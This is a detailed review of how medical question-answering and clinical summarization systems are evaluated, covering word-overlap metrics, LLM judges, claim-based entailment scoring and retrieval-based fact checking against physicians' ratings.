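The Chinese results are the strongest evidence for the older metrics. On the skin questions, BERTScore (0.39) and ROUGE-2 (0.38) match the LLM judges. On MedDialog, BERTScore outperforms all three judges, and ROUGE-2 matches them. Yim and colleagues attribute this to the shorter answers in these sets. When the whole answer is a diagnosis and a line of advice, there are few other ways to word a correct answer.

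ROUGE-2 does much better than ROUGE-1 here, probably because the team split the Chinese text into single characters before counting. Most medical terms take two or more characters, so a shared pair of characters is more likely than a shared single character to indicate a shared term. The rating task may also have helped, since these metrics come closer to measuring consistency with a reference than overall quality. However, neither explanation accounts for the Chinese wound answers, where BERTScore scored 0.12 and GPT-4o 0.39 against the same kind of rating.

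The older metrics also need less computation. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) ran two small open judges on a pair of consumer graphics cards, and the judges took an average of 85 and 200 seconds per summary. ROUGE takes a fraction of a second and needs no graphics card, and no patient data has to leave the hospital. With fixed settings, it also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas an LLM judge's score can vary between runs, and its maker can alter or withdraw the model. A developer who compares nightly versions of one system may reasonably use ROUGE or BERTScore to notice a sudden drop, because that doesn't require the metric to be right about any single answer.

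### Physicians' own answers as candidates

A metric's scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a good answer scores. Yim and colleagues measured this on the wound questions, each of which has three reference answers by physicians. They treated one of the three as a model's answer and scored it against the other two. They scored GPT-4o's answers against all three. The last row of the table gives the experts' own judgments. For the physicians' answers, it is the share that their colleagues found acceptable.

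| Scorer | Physician's answer, English | GPT-4o's answer, English | Physician's answer, Chinese | GPT-4o's answer, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.496 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.783 |
| Experts | 0.975 | 0.863 | 0.975 | 0.661 |

Experts accepted 97.5% of their colleagues' answers, but BLEU gave the English ones 0.047 out of 1. A model that wrote as well as a physician would also score close to zero, because two physicians who agree about a wound rarely choose the same words.

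The automatic scorers also got the order wrong. In both languages the experts rated the physicians' answers above GPT-4o's, by a wide margin in Chinese, but every automatic scorer gave GPT-4o's answers higher scores. The study design may explain part of this, because GPT-4o's answers were compared with three references and the physicians' with only two. That could explain the tiny gaps in BERTScore, but it is a less convincing explanation for the Chinese ROUGE-L results, where GPT-4o's answers scored more than double the physicians'. In one row GPT-4o was also judging its own answers, and a judge may give higher scores to text from its own model.

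In their other experiment, the team varied how many references a judge received. With none, the judge had only the patient's question and photographs. The table shows the average correlation with the English ratings.

| Judge and question set | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, skin | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, skin | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
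| GPT-4o, wounds | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, wounds | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

On the skin questions, the first reference answer more than doubled the correlation with physicians' ratings, and further ones added little or lowered it. On the wound questions, every extra reference raised the correlation. The skin references are more varied because some come from an online forum where doctors suggested different diagnoses. When references disagree, the judge has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. In one case, most of the references favored psoriasis, while the candidate answer suggested parapsoriasis and a visit to a dermatologist. GPT-4o gave the answer 0 and Gemini gave it 0.5.

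The drop without any reference suggests that these judges relied on the physicians' answers for much of their medical knowledge. A newer model with more medical knowledge might show a smaller drop, but a developer would have to test that.

### Equivalence labels and exact match

MORQA's English raters marked the quality of answers, whereas *Who Judges the Judge?* (2026), by Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, had a physician mark whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. The physician labeled 500 French answers, which came from five models answering the same 100 questions. The Pearson correlation with the physician's labels was 0.25 for ROUGE-L, 0.17 for BLEU, 0.15 for BERTScore and 0.45 for the best LLM judge, Qwen3-Next-80B.

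The study's results imply that the physician accepted 150 of the 500 answers as equivalent, or 30%. With that share, a correlation of 0.25 means that the average ROUGE-L score of the equivalent answers is a little over half a standard deviation above that of the others. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen equivalent answer outscores a randomly chosen non-equivalent one about 66% of the time. For BERTScore the figure is about 59%, and chance would give 50%.

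One physician assigned almost all of the labels. A second clinician checked only ten answers and agreed on nine. The result is also specific to the five models that generated the answers, all small by current standards.

Exact match rejects even more answers that physicians accept. In MedQADE, the benchmark by Philipp and colleagues, no model reproduced the reference verbatim on 3,040 of the 3,800 questions. On those questions, physicians accepted 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers (about 1,750), 51.6% of GPT-5 Nano's, 37.9% of Gemma 3 27B's, and 17.0% and 15.9% of the two smallest models'. Across all five models, exact match rejects about 5,400 answers to these questions that physicians accepted.

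Exact match also narrows the differences between models. Only 760 questions have a verbatim match from any model, so no model can score above 20%. By the physicians' verdicts, the models scored between 17.8% and 66.0%. The 20% ceiling applies only to this sample, because the team deliberately drew four-fifths of its questions from those without a match.

### Earlier results on summaries, reports and notes

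Researchers had found weak and uneven correlations between word-overlap metrics and human ratings well before LLM judges became common. In BioASQ, a yearly contest in answering biomedical questions, human assessors mark paragraph-length answers on readability, recall, precision and repetition, and the average of the four is the manual score (*Harnessing Collective Intelligence of LLMs for Robust Biomedical QA*, 2025). *Classification Betters Regression in Query-based Multi-document Summarisation Techniques for Question Answering* (2019) compares human scores with ROUGE over 28 sets of contest results. ROUGE precision and F1 correlated clearly with the human scores. ROUGE recall correlated poorly, and hardly at all once the analysis accounted for the separate sets. Longer answers tend to have higher recall, but they should lose marks for precision and repetition.

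Figures were higher for consultation notes, which doctors write after seeing a patient. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues had five clinicians listen to 57 mock consultations and correct five notes on each, four by a model and one by the consulting doctor. The team timed each correction and compared the times with scores from 18 metrics, using three different references. The table shows Spearman's correlation with editing time, with signs adjusted so that higher is better. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other.

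| Reference | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluating clinician's own working notes | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| The consulting doctor's note | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| The corrected version of the note under test | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The high figures in the last row are close to circular. A corrected note starts as a copy of the note under test, so the more the clinician has to change, the less the two overlap and the longer the editing takes. With independent references, ROUGE-L correlated less strongly with editing time than the number of sentences in the note did (0.41). Levenshtein distance did best throughout, probably because it counts edits and the clinicians' task was editing.

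A year later, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*. They tested 21 metrics on seven sets of clinical text in which annotators had marked the correct, missing and invented facts. ROUGE-L correlated at 0.78 with a combined score for factual precision and recall on 54 long consultation notes, but at 0.38 on 400 short summaries of doctor–patient dialogues. The team points out that the reference notes for the consultations had begun as drafts by a summarization model, which makes shared wording more likely. ROUGE's agreement with annotators on clinical notes may therefore depend on how the references were written.

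Radiology reports fall in between. *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models* (Tie, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 metrics on the "impression", the part of a scan report that sums up the findings. A nuclear medicine physician scored impressions written by four models for 200 reports. ROUGE-L correlated with those scores at 0.398. BARTScore, which uses a language model to compute how probable the candidate is given the reference, reached 0.474, and 0.568 after further training on PET reports. A second physician scored 20 of the cases, and the two physicians' scores correlated at 0.654.

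In *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 196 studies that applied LLMs to real patient records and found only three that had compared automatic metrics with another form of evaluation. They cite Van Veen and colleagues (2024), who found that BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore correlated at between 0.08 and 0.24 with ratings of the completeness, correctness and conciseness of clinical text summaries. Du's team concludes that no metric correlates with expert evaluation, which is too strong because they also list a correlation of 0.568 for PET reports. Vasilev and colleagues had physicians rate 180 summaries of patient records in Moscow and also found low correlations, with BERTScore correlating more strongly than the word-overlap metrics.

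### What a correlation leaves out

All of these figures depend on what the physicians rated. A physician who rates quality can give full marks to an answer that differs from the reference, which lowers the correlation for a metric that correctly detects the difference. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) had LLMs summarize patients' records for tumor boards, meetings at which cancer specialists discuss a patient's treatment, and predict the boards' recommendations. They collected about 13,000 expert judgments of the results. Many of the oncologists who rated the summaries had also written the references, and they often gave high marks to summaries quite unlike their own.

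In one published example, the oncologist's own summary describes a cancer found by biopsy of the right upper lobe of the lung, but Gemini's summary of the same patient puts the tumor in the left upper lobe. The oncologist gave Gemini's summary 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Either the oncologist's summary names the wrong lung or the oncologist missed Gemini's error. In both cases, a metric that penalized the mismatch would look worse when compared with the oncologist's rating.

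The recommendations allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of rating. At two of the three sites that predicted them, raters marked how consistent each prediction was with the board's actual decision. Correlations with these ratings were 0.52 and 0.65 for a GPT-based judge and 0.24 and 0.27 for ROUGE. At the third site, an oncologist rated the predictions on a general scale, and the correlations were 0.30 for the same judge and 0.18 for ROUGE. The sites also differ in patients and models, so the kind of rating may not be the only cause of the difference.

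Correlations also shrink when the answers are all about equally good. At a regional US cancer center, 91% of the overall ratings of summaries were 4 or 5 out of 5. Every automatic scorer the team tried on the descriptions of patients there correlated with the ratings at less than 0.08, including the LLM judges and the team's own fact-by-fact metric, TBFact. Statisticians have a formula for this effect. If a metric correlates at r over the full range of quality, and a new sample has only a fraction u of the original spread in quality, the expected correlation in the new sample is

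r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the spread in answer quality halved, a metric's correlation with physicians' ratings would fall from 0.60 to 0.35 without the metric becoming any less accurate, assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter. As models improve and their answers cluster near the top of the scale, all scorers will tend to show lower correlations.

Disagreement among physicians also lowers a metric's correlation with their ratings. The cancer center used 13 oncologists, and the judge's correlation with individual oncologists ranged from −0.08, for the one with the most ratings, to 0.43. A metric can correlate with a physician more strongly than two physicians correlate with each other. Suppose that each physician's score is a shared opinion plus independent noise. If two physicians correlate at 0.654, as in the PET study, a metric that captured the shared opinion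 perfectly would correlate with either of them at √0.654, or about 0.81. The retrained BARTScore, at 0.568, therefore has more room for improvement than a comparison with the second reader suggests.

A metric that is weak on single answers may still rank models correctly, but it is less likely to when the models are close. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) studied summaries of general text. When they kept only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by the small margins common in practice, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was near 0. LLM judges can have the same difficulty. In the tumor-board study, the system that a GPT judge scored highest on average was the best one in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

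A single correlation also mixes errors that a metric catches with errors that it misses. Ben Abacha and colleagues measured omitted and invented facts separately for the 400 dialogue summaries. BERTScore recall correlated at −0.71 with the rate of omitted facts, a strong result, since a good metric should fall as omissions rise. Its correlation with the rate of invented facts was only 0.02. For ROUGE-L recall, the correlations were −0.58 and 0.02. Adding an invented drug or symptom to a summary leaves recall unchanged. The best metric for inventions, a version of BARTScore that gives extra weight to medical terms, reached only −0.46. The two small LLM judges that Vasilev and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. On one model's summaries, each judge found only two of the nine that experts had marked as containing invented facts.

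A scorer can correlate very highly with physicians' ratings and still accept dangerous answers. Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 are correct, 45 name the wrong drug and 5 name the right drug at ten times the dose. A scorer that accepts every answer with the right drug name passes the 50 correct answers and all 5 overdoses, yet its correlation with the physicians' verdicts is 0.90.

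## How entailment-based scores are built and tested

To catch a tenfold overdose in an otherwise correct answer, a scorer has to compare the meaning of the answer with that of the reference text. Entailment-based scores do this with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text must be true if another is. A program can run the test once on the whole answer or separately on each claim.

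### Natural language inference

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, the premise "The chest X-ray shows a large left pneumothorax" entails "There is air around the left lung" and contradicts "The left lung is fully expanded". It is neutral towards "The patient smokes", which could be true or false given the premise.

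Older NLI models learned these labels from examples. SNLI and MultiNLI, two collections of general English, contain hundreds of thousands of labeled pairs, but few of them require medical knowledge. Alexey Romanov and Chaitanya Shivade released MedNLI in 2018 to fill that gap. They took sentences from hospital records and had doctors write three statements about each patient, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false, which gave about 14,000 pairs. *OLAPH* (2024), a paper on long biomedical answers, describes a typical way to use these collections. The team started with BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, and trained it further on all three. They preferred it to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 because many medical researchers already use models like BioBERT and pay nothing per call.

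LLMs can judge entailment from an instruction and a couple of examples. In *DocLens*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reduced the choice to "entails" or "does not entail" and tested three models on MedNLI. GPT-4 was right on 92.8% of pairs, compared with 84.8% for the small open model Mistral 7B and 81.9% for TRUE, a model trained specifically for NLI. MedNLI pairs are short, so checking a claim against a long answer is probably harder.

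### Testing the whole answer

The simplest entailment score comes from running an NLI model on the two complete answers. If an answer is a bare phrase, the program should first combine it with the question to make a statement that can be true or false. For example, "Adrenaline" becomes "The first treatment for anaphylaxis is adrenaline."

A one-way test passes a candidate if it entails the reference. In the epinephrine example, "Give intramuscular epinephrine 0.5 mg immediately, then lay the patient flat and call for help" passes because anyone who accepts it must also accept the reference, "Give intramuscular epinephrine immediately". A two-way test also requires the reference to entail the candidate, so it rejects this valid answer because the reference doesn't mention the dose or the extra steps. Applied strictly, it also rejects "Inject adrenaline into the thigh muscle right away", because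 the reference does not name the thigh.

The one-way test fits the first condition in Bulian's definition of equivalence, that the candidate contain at least the same relevant information as the reference, but it cannot enforce the condition that the candidate add nothing misleading. "Give intramuscular epinephrine 5 mg immediately" still entails the reference, so it passes with ten times the usual dose. The two-way test rejects any answer that states a dose, right or wrong, because the reference doesn't give one. Adding the dose to the reference would make the overdose contradict it, but a correct answer that left out the dose would then fail.

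A whole-answer test is also all or nothing, so a ten-sentence reply that omits one recommendation gets the same 0 as a reply about a different disease.

### Testing claim by claim

Claim-based scores give partial credit. A physician or an LLM splits the reference into claims, and the scorer tests whether the whole candidate entails each one. Claim recall is the share of these claims that the candidate entails. The scorer then splits the candidate into claims, and claim precision is the share of them that the whole reference entails.

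Suppose a patient asks what to do at home after a severe reaction to peanuts. The reference answer contains four claims, and the candidate answer entails three of them.

| Reference claim | Does the candidate entail it? |
|---|---|
| Carry two epinephrine auto-injectors at all times | Yes |
| Avoid peanuts | Yes |
| See an allergist | Yes |
| Return to the hospital if the symptoms come back | No |

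The candidate contains six claims, and the reference supports four.

| Candidate claim | Does the reference support it? |
|---|---|
| You need two adrenaline pens | Yes |
| Take the pens everywhere you go | Yes |
| Don't eat peanuts | Yes |
| Book an appointment with an allergist | Yes |
| Wear a medical alert bracelet | No |
| If your throat swells, try an antihistamine before the pen | No |

Recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and precision is 4/6, or 0.67. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.67 / (0.75 + 0.67), or 0.71.

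The unsupported claims lower precision equally, although the bracelet is sensible advice and trying an antihistamine first could kill the patient by delaying the epinephrine. The score also depends on how the splitter divides the answer into claims. If it joined the two claims about the pens, precision would fall to 3/5, or 0.60, even though the answer was the same.

### Medical systems built on claims

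Medical versions of this method differ in who writes the claims and which text the scorer tests them against. In *K-QA*, physicians did most of the work. Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) collected 1,212 questions that patients had typed to K Health, an online clinic, and had six physicians answer 201 of them. Another six split the answers into 1,589 statements, starting from drafts by GPT-4. They labeled 892 statements "must have", meaning crucial to tell the patient, and 697 "nice to have". K-QA then computes two scores:

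Comprehensiveness = must-have statements that the candidate entails / all must-have statements

Hallucination rate = number of statements of either kind that the candidate contradicts

Comprehensiveness is claim recall computed only over the crucial claims. The best system in the study, GPT-4 with three sample answers in its prompt, scored 67.7%. Preparing the 201 answers took about 450 hours and cost about $29,500, or nearly $150 per question.

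DocLens uses GPT-4 to write the claims and computes claim recall and claim precision, mainly for clinical notes and summaries. Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, introduced TBFact for summaries that doctors read out at tumor boards. An LLM extracts the claims from both texts and rates each one's importance as high, medium or low. A claim that the other text fully entails earns 1 point, a partly entailed claim earns 0.5, and the rest earn 0. Besides the score, the program lists reference claims that the candidate missed as omissions and candidate claims that the reference does not support as possible inventions, so a developer can see what to fix.

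*ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) scores notes of Thai consultations. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts facts from the transcript, and GPT-5.4-mini checks which of them the note entails. For precision, GPT-5 checks each statement in the note against the transcript. The note is already a list of statements, so it doesn't need to be split. Neither score needs a physician's note as a reference.

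Three of these teams compared their judge's decisions on single claims with clinicians' decisions.

| System | Judge | Claims checked | Judge agrees with clinicians | Clinicians agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-QA (2024) | GPT-4 | 402, by three physicians | 83.0% | 83.2% (kappa 0.70) |
| TBFact (2025) | An LLM | Claims from 71 patients' records | 88% | 97.6% |
| ASCRIBE (2026), completeness | GPT-5.4-mini | 571, by one physician | 88.3% (kappa 0.76) | Not measured |
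| ASCRIBE (2026), precision | GPT-5 | 240, by one physician | 88.8% (kappa 0.70) | Not measured |

The K-QA row makes GPT-4 look slightly better than it was. Two physicians agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three physicians 83.0% of the time. A majority label is steadier than one physician's, so a judge as good as the physicians would probably have matched it more often than two physicians matched each other.

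The judges err more often in one direction than the other. The rates reported for ASCRIBE's completeness judge imply that it rejected about 62 of the 353 facts that the physician accepted, and accepted about 5 of the 218 that the physician rejected. It therefore understates completeness, with 52% of the facts counted as present in the notes, compared with 62% by the physician's count.

Xie and colleagues compared scores for whole notes instead. They took pairs of notes that two metrics ranked in opposite orders and had three medical experts judge each pair. For each note, the experts estimated what share of the reference claims listed by GPT-4 it entailed. The table gives Spearman's correlation with the experts' completeness scores for two sections of the note.

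| Rival metric | Examination: rival | Examination: claim recall by GPT-4 | Assessment and plan: rival | Assessment and plan: claim recall by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.33 | 0.79 | −0.39 | 0.73 |
| MEDCON recall (shared medical concepts) | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Claim recall by TRUE | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Claim recall by Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

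GPT-4 did best in every comparison. The design exaggerates the gaps because the team left out every pair on which the two metrics agreed, which was most of them. The figures therefore can't be compared with ROUGE correlations from other studies. The experts also used GPT-4's list of claims, so the study tests the entailment decisions more than the choice of claims.

Mistral's errors show how a weak judge can accept a note that omits part of a reference claim. For the claim that a patient's heart murmur was "unchanged", Mistral passed a note that mentioned the murmur without that word. For the claim that the abdomen had "no masses or tenderness", it passed a note that reported only no tenderness, and its explanation was that this could indicate no masses. Mistral gave that second note a score of 100%, while the experts gave it 33%.

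### Claims that lose their context

Critics of claim-based scoring object that splitting an answer into separate claims can change what its statements mean. "Avoid ibuprofen in the last three months of pregnancy" becomes wrong for most people if the splitter shortens it to "Avoid ibuprofen". Manes and colleagues give a harder case, in which a physician recommends one of two types of blood-pressure drug, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, for patients with diabetes. Doctors do not advise taking both. If the reference contained the claims "Take an ACE inhibitor" and "Take an ARB", a correct answer that recommended one of them would get a recall of 0.5, and a harmful answer that recommended both would get 1.

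The physicians solved this by keeping the choice inside one must-have statement, that treatment includes either drug "but not both". They put additional drugs that a patient could combine with each into nice-to-have statements. Under ASCRIBE's general rule for such cases, each fact must make sense on its own and contain one idea, but a clause that gives a cause or a time stays attached if it would mean little alone. *MedScore* (2025), which checks long medical answers without a reference, also tries to keep the conditions that limit a claim.

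These rules reduce the problem, but the splitter still affects the score. In a check by one physician, ASCRIBE's extractor recovered 92.3% of the facts on a physician's own list, and 16% of the facts it produced either had no match on that list or contained excess detail. *MedScore* reports that scores vary significantly with the splitting method, the collection of evidence and the LLM, and recommends against relying on a single score. A developer comparing two models therefore needs to use the same splitter for both and, ideally, to repeat the comparison with a second splitter.

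### Claims that matter more than others

Plain claim recall treats a missed drug allergy like a missed detail about the patient's job. The usual remedy is to attach a weight to each claim. Manes and colleagues write the general formula as a sum over all the reference statements:

Score = sum of w(s) × f(s)

Here w(s) is the weight of statement s, and f(s) is 1 if the candidate has the required relation to s, such as entailing it, and 0 otherwise. For comprehensiveness, w(s) is 1 for must-have statements and 0 for the rest, and the program divides the sum by the number of must-have statements.

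ASCRIBE grades facts on six levels of significance, and its "impact" score counts only the top three: facts that affect the diagnosis, facts that affect the treatment, and facts that medical records must contain, such as allergies and smoking. On 44 consultations from a Thai clinic, notes that GPT-5.4 wrote from a standard prompt entailed 55.7% of all the facts but 64.3% of the significant ones, so the plain score understated how useful the notes were for treating patients.

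Weights help only if the labels are right. In ASCRIBE's check, an LLM matched one physician's six-level labels on 81.1% of the facts, with a kappa of 0.74. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o chose the must-have statements, and a medical student who labeled 293 statements from seven questions agreed on 80.9%, with a kappa of only 0.55. TBFact's importance labels matched human ones exactly in 60% of cases and within one level in 93%. The second measure is lenient, because on a three-level scale the only larger error is confusing high with low. The task was also hard for people, as the annotators matched each other exactly in 66% of cases.

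Even perfect labels might not reproduce a clinician's opinion of the whole text. In a 2026 tumor-board study by Yim and colleagues, oncologists graded summaries both fact by fact and on an overall scale of 1 to 5. At a multi-hospital molecular tumor board, the oncologists found only 44% to 46% of the reference facts in the summaries, yet their overall ratings averaged 3.3 to 3.6. TBFact's recall on these summaries correlated at 0.78 with the oncologists' fact-by-fact recall, but its F1 correlated at only 0.46 with their overall ratings. The oncologists' opinion of a summary depended on more than the number of facts it contained, and Yim and colleagues conclude that fact-based scores need some further, non-linear weighting of facts.

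TBFact did worse at Stanford, where its recall correlated at 0.27 with the fact-by-fact grades. Summaries there had a strict length limit and contained more than 92% of the reference facts on average, which left little variation to detect.

### Omissions, additions and contradictions

A candidate that does not entail a reference claim may contradict the claim or just not mention it. Scorers that use only two labels, such as DocLens, treat these cases alike, but K-QA separates them. A candidate that omits a must-have statement loses comprehensiveness, while one that contradicts it also raises the hallucination rate. In one K-QA example, the physician states that combining the drugs Buspar and Zoloft may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction, but the model answers that the two have no known major interactions. The scorer correctly counts this as a hallucination.

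Counting contradictions has two weaknesses. An empty answer contradicts nothing and gets a perfect hallucination rate, so the rate means little without a comprehensiveness score. The count also misses errors on any subject the reference does not mention. In the peanut example, the advice to try an antihistamine first contradicts none of the four reference claims, so the hallucination rate is 0. Claim precision penalizes that advice, but it also penalizes the harmless claim about the bracelet.

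*Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) reuses K-QA's statements with a stricter rule. An answer gets a factuality score of 0 if it contradicts any statement and 1 otherwise. Correct claims therefore can't offset a dangerous one, but one minor contradiction lowers the score as much as five serious ones. The rule still misses errors on subjects the reference doesn't cover.

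Telling a good addition from a bad one requires a source beyond the reference answer, and for patient summaries the obvious source is the patient's record. Yim and colleagues found that, at the molecular tumor board, TBFact's precision correlated negatively (−0.48) with precision based on the oncologists' fact-by-fact ratings. The generated summaries were usually longer than the references, and the oncologists, who could consult the record, credited true additions that TBFact counted as errors.

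The team therefore built a version that tests each claim against the whole record and needs no reference. At a skin cancer center in Essen, it agreed with the oncologists less than the original did. The average of three correlation measures fell from 0.29 to 0.14 for case summaries, and from 0.23 to 0.02 for treatment recommendations. An open model from Google's Gemma family had the lowest human ratings for its recommendations, but the record supported 61% of their content. A long record supports many statements that are true but irrelevant, so an answer can score well even if it misses the main issue.

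### Checking claims against the medical literature

General medical questions have no patient record to check against, so systems such as MedScore search a large collection of medical texts and ask an LLM whether the retrieved passages support each claim. This method needs no reference answer, but it measures only precision and, as *MedScore* acknowledges, cannot detect missing information.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested how many errors this method catches. They used MedExpert, a set of 540 questions on mental health and prenatal care with long answers in which clinicians had marked false passages. Five clinicians re-examined the 225 sentences with a marked error and confirmed the error in only 86. In 29 of the other 139, the original clinician had marked an omission as a false statement, so people also confuse the two.

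The pipeline used MedScore to split the answers into claims, retrieved ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30.3 million, and had an LLM label the claim "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or "ambiguous". A sentence counted as wrong if any of its claims counted as wrong. The table shows results on the 225 sentences for the strongest combination of recent tools, the Qwen3 retriever and GPT-5.4.

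| Labels that count as an error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 56.4% | 25.6% | 35.2% |
| Refuted, no evidence | 46.8% | 41.9% | 44.2% |
| Refuted, no evidence, ambiguous | 47.1% | 55.8% | 51.1% |

The system misses three errors in four if only refuted claims count as errors. Counting every claim without clear support raises the share it finds to just over half, but most of its alarms are then false. Flagging all 225 sentences would give a precision of 38.2%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 55.3%, a higher F1 than any row of the table. The sample is unusually hard, because at least one clinician had originally objected to each sentence. The same pipeline reached an F1 of 72.5% on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims for which the collection held most of the relevant papers.

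To find out where the method fails, the team had Claude Opus 4.7 label the faults in 200 passages from each of four retrievers. Its labels agreed with human ones at 0.86 on a sample of 50. The table compares MedCPT, a widely used medical retriever, with Qwen3, the best of the four. A passage can have several faults.

| Fault in the retrieved passage | MedCPT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the claim | 35% | 14% |
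| Related subject, but not the one in the claim | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Scope too broad or too narrow, such as the wrong group of patients | 57.5% | 56% |
| Weak source | 62% | 46.5% |
| Mentions the subject without affirming or denying the claim | 46.5% | 41% |
| Badly cut passage | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| No fault of any kind | 2% | 14.5% |

Claude also labeled the reasoning of six LLMs on 281 claims, with an agreement of 0.80 on 60 cases. The next table shows GPT-5.4, which reasoned best, and Mistral Small 3, which reasoned worst.

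| Fault in the reasoning | GPT-5.4 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped relevant passages | 3.2% | 20.6% |
| Relied on off-topic or weak passages | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Misread a passage | 1.4% | 16.0% |
| Overreached, for example by treating evidence that does not contradict the claim as refuting it | 6.4% | 18.1% |
| Failed to reconcile conflicting passages | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| Missed a clinically obvious point | 1.8% | 3.2% |
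| Too confident | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Not confident enough | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Verdict did not match the reasoning | 0.4% | 0% |
| Used information not in the passages | 0% | 2.8% |
| No fault at any step | 89% | 64% |

Mistral Small 3 nevertheless found more of the clinicians' errors, with a recall of 34.9% against GPT-5.4's 25.6%. Huang and colleagues attribute this mostly to lucky guesses. A judge that often mistakes missing evidence for contradicting evidence will reject more claims, and some of those claims will happen to be wrong. The gap is also small, at about 30 errors against 22.

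GPT-5.4's reasoning was sound for 89% of the claims, but it still missed most of the errors, which suggests that the main weakness is the evidence it received. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high used eight times as many reasoning tokens, but recall stayed at 25.6%. Searching the web with Google instead of the fixed collection lowered recall to 15–17%.

Huang and colleagues call these fundamental limits of the method, but that claim goes further than their evidence. They had 86 confirmed errors in two specialties, and the best reasoner among their six verifiers was GPT-5.4. The verifiers also had to judge from ten passages chosen in advance. The team suggests trying a stronger model that plans its own searches, which might do better.

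Scoring against a physician's reference answer removes the search for evidence, where most of the faults arose, but the scorer must still recognize the same fact stated in different forms. In one of the study's examples, a verifier may have to check the claim that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours against a passage that gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram. The two agree for a 60 kg adult, whose range is 300 to 600 mg, but a judge has to assume a weight and do the arithmetic.

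## How an LLM judge of equivalence is built

An LLM judge can compare a whole candidate answer with the reference in one step, without first splitting either into claims. Its builder writes a prompt containing the instructions and both texts, and a general-purpose model replies with a label. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical tasks, published up to February 2026. Prompt design was part of the method in 132 of them, and only ten trained the judge further, so most builders control their judge through the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. OpenAI's models served as the judge in 90 studies, and the most common single choice was GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

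### What the judge sees

A basic LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long medical dialogues, instructs its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to use only these three texts. The question is necessary because it determines which details are relevant, as in Bulian's definition of equivalence.

The builder of a judge also decides what information to withhold from it. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tests models on records of real emergency visits for chest pain. Its judge compares the submitted diagnoses with the patient's discharge diagnoses. The judge also receives the emergency department's main diagnosis and a billing code as background, which the submission need not match. The prompt presents every submission as an emergency physician's list and leaves out the transcript, the cost of the tests and whether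 a model wrote the list. Hiding the author removes the most obvious reason for favoritism, although a judge might still recognize the style of its own model family.

### How the instruction treats wording and detail

The shortest instructions leave equivalence undefined. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, uses the instruction "determine if the predicted answer is semantically equivalent to the ground truth". Its judge, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, disagreed with GPT-5 on about 39 of 500 examples. Some of those disagreements may be mistakes, but two careful readers could also interpret the instruction differently.

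Longer instructions to the judge cover synonyms, added detail and missing detail. A good rule for synonyms comes from *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a Polish–English study of primary-care diagnosis. Its human reviewers accepted abbreviations, synonyms and translations "when they denoted the same condition" and compared the text of the diagnosis, not its billing code.

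*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, prompts its judge to assume that the reference is "a correct but often incomplete exam solution", so a candidate answer can include more detail than the reference without losing credit. *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark in nine languages with GPT-5.5 as judge, also allows correct and relevant additions, but has the judge penalize those that are wrong, misleading or distracting.

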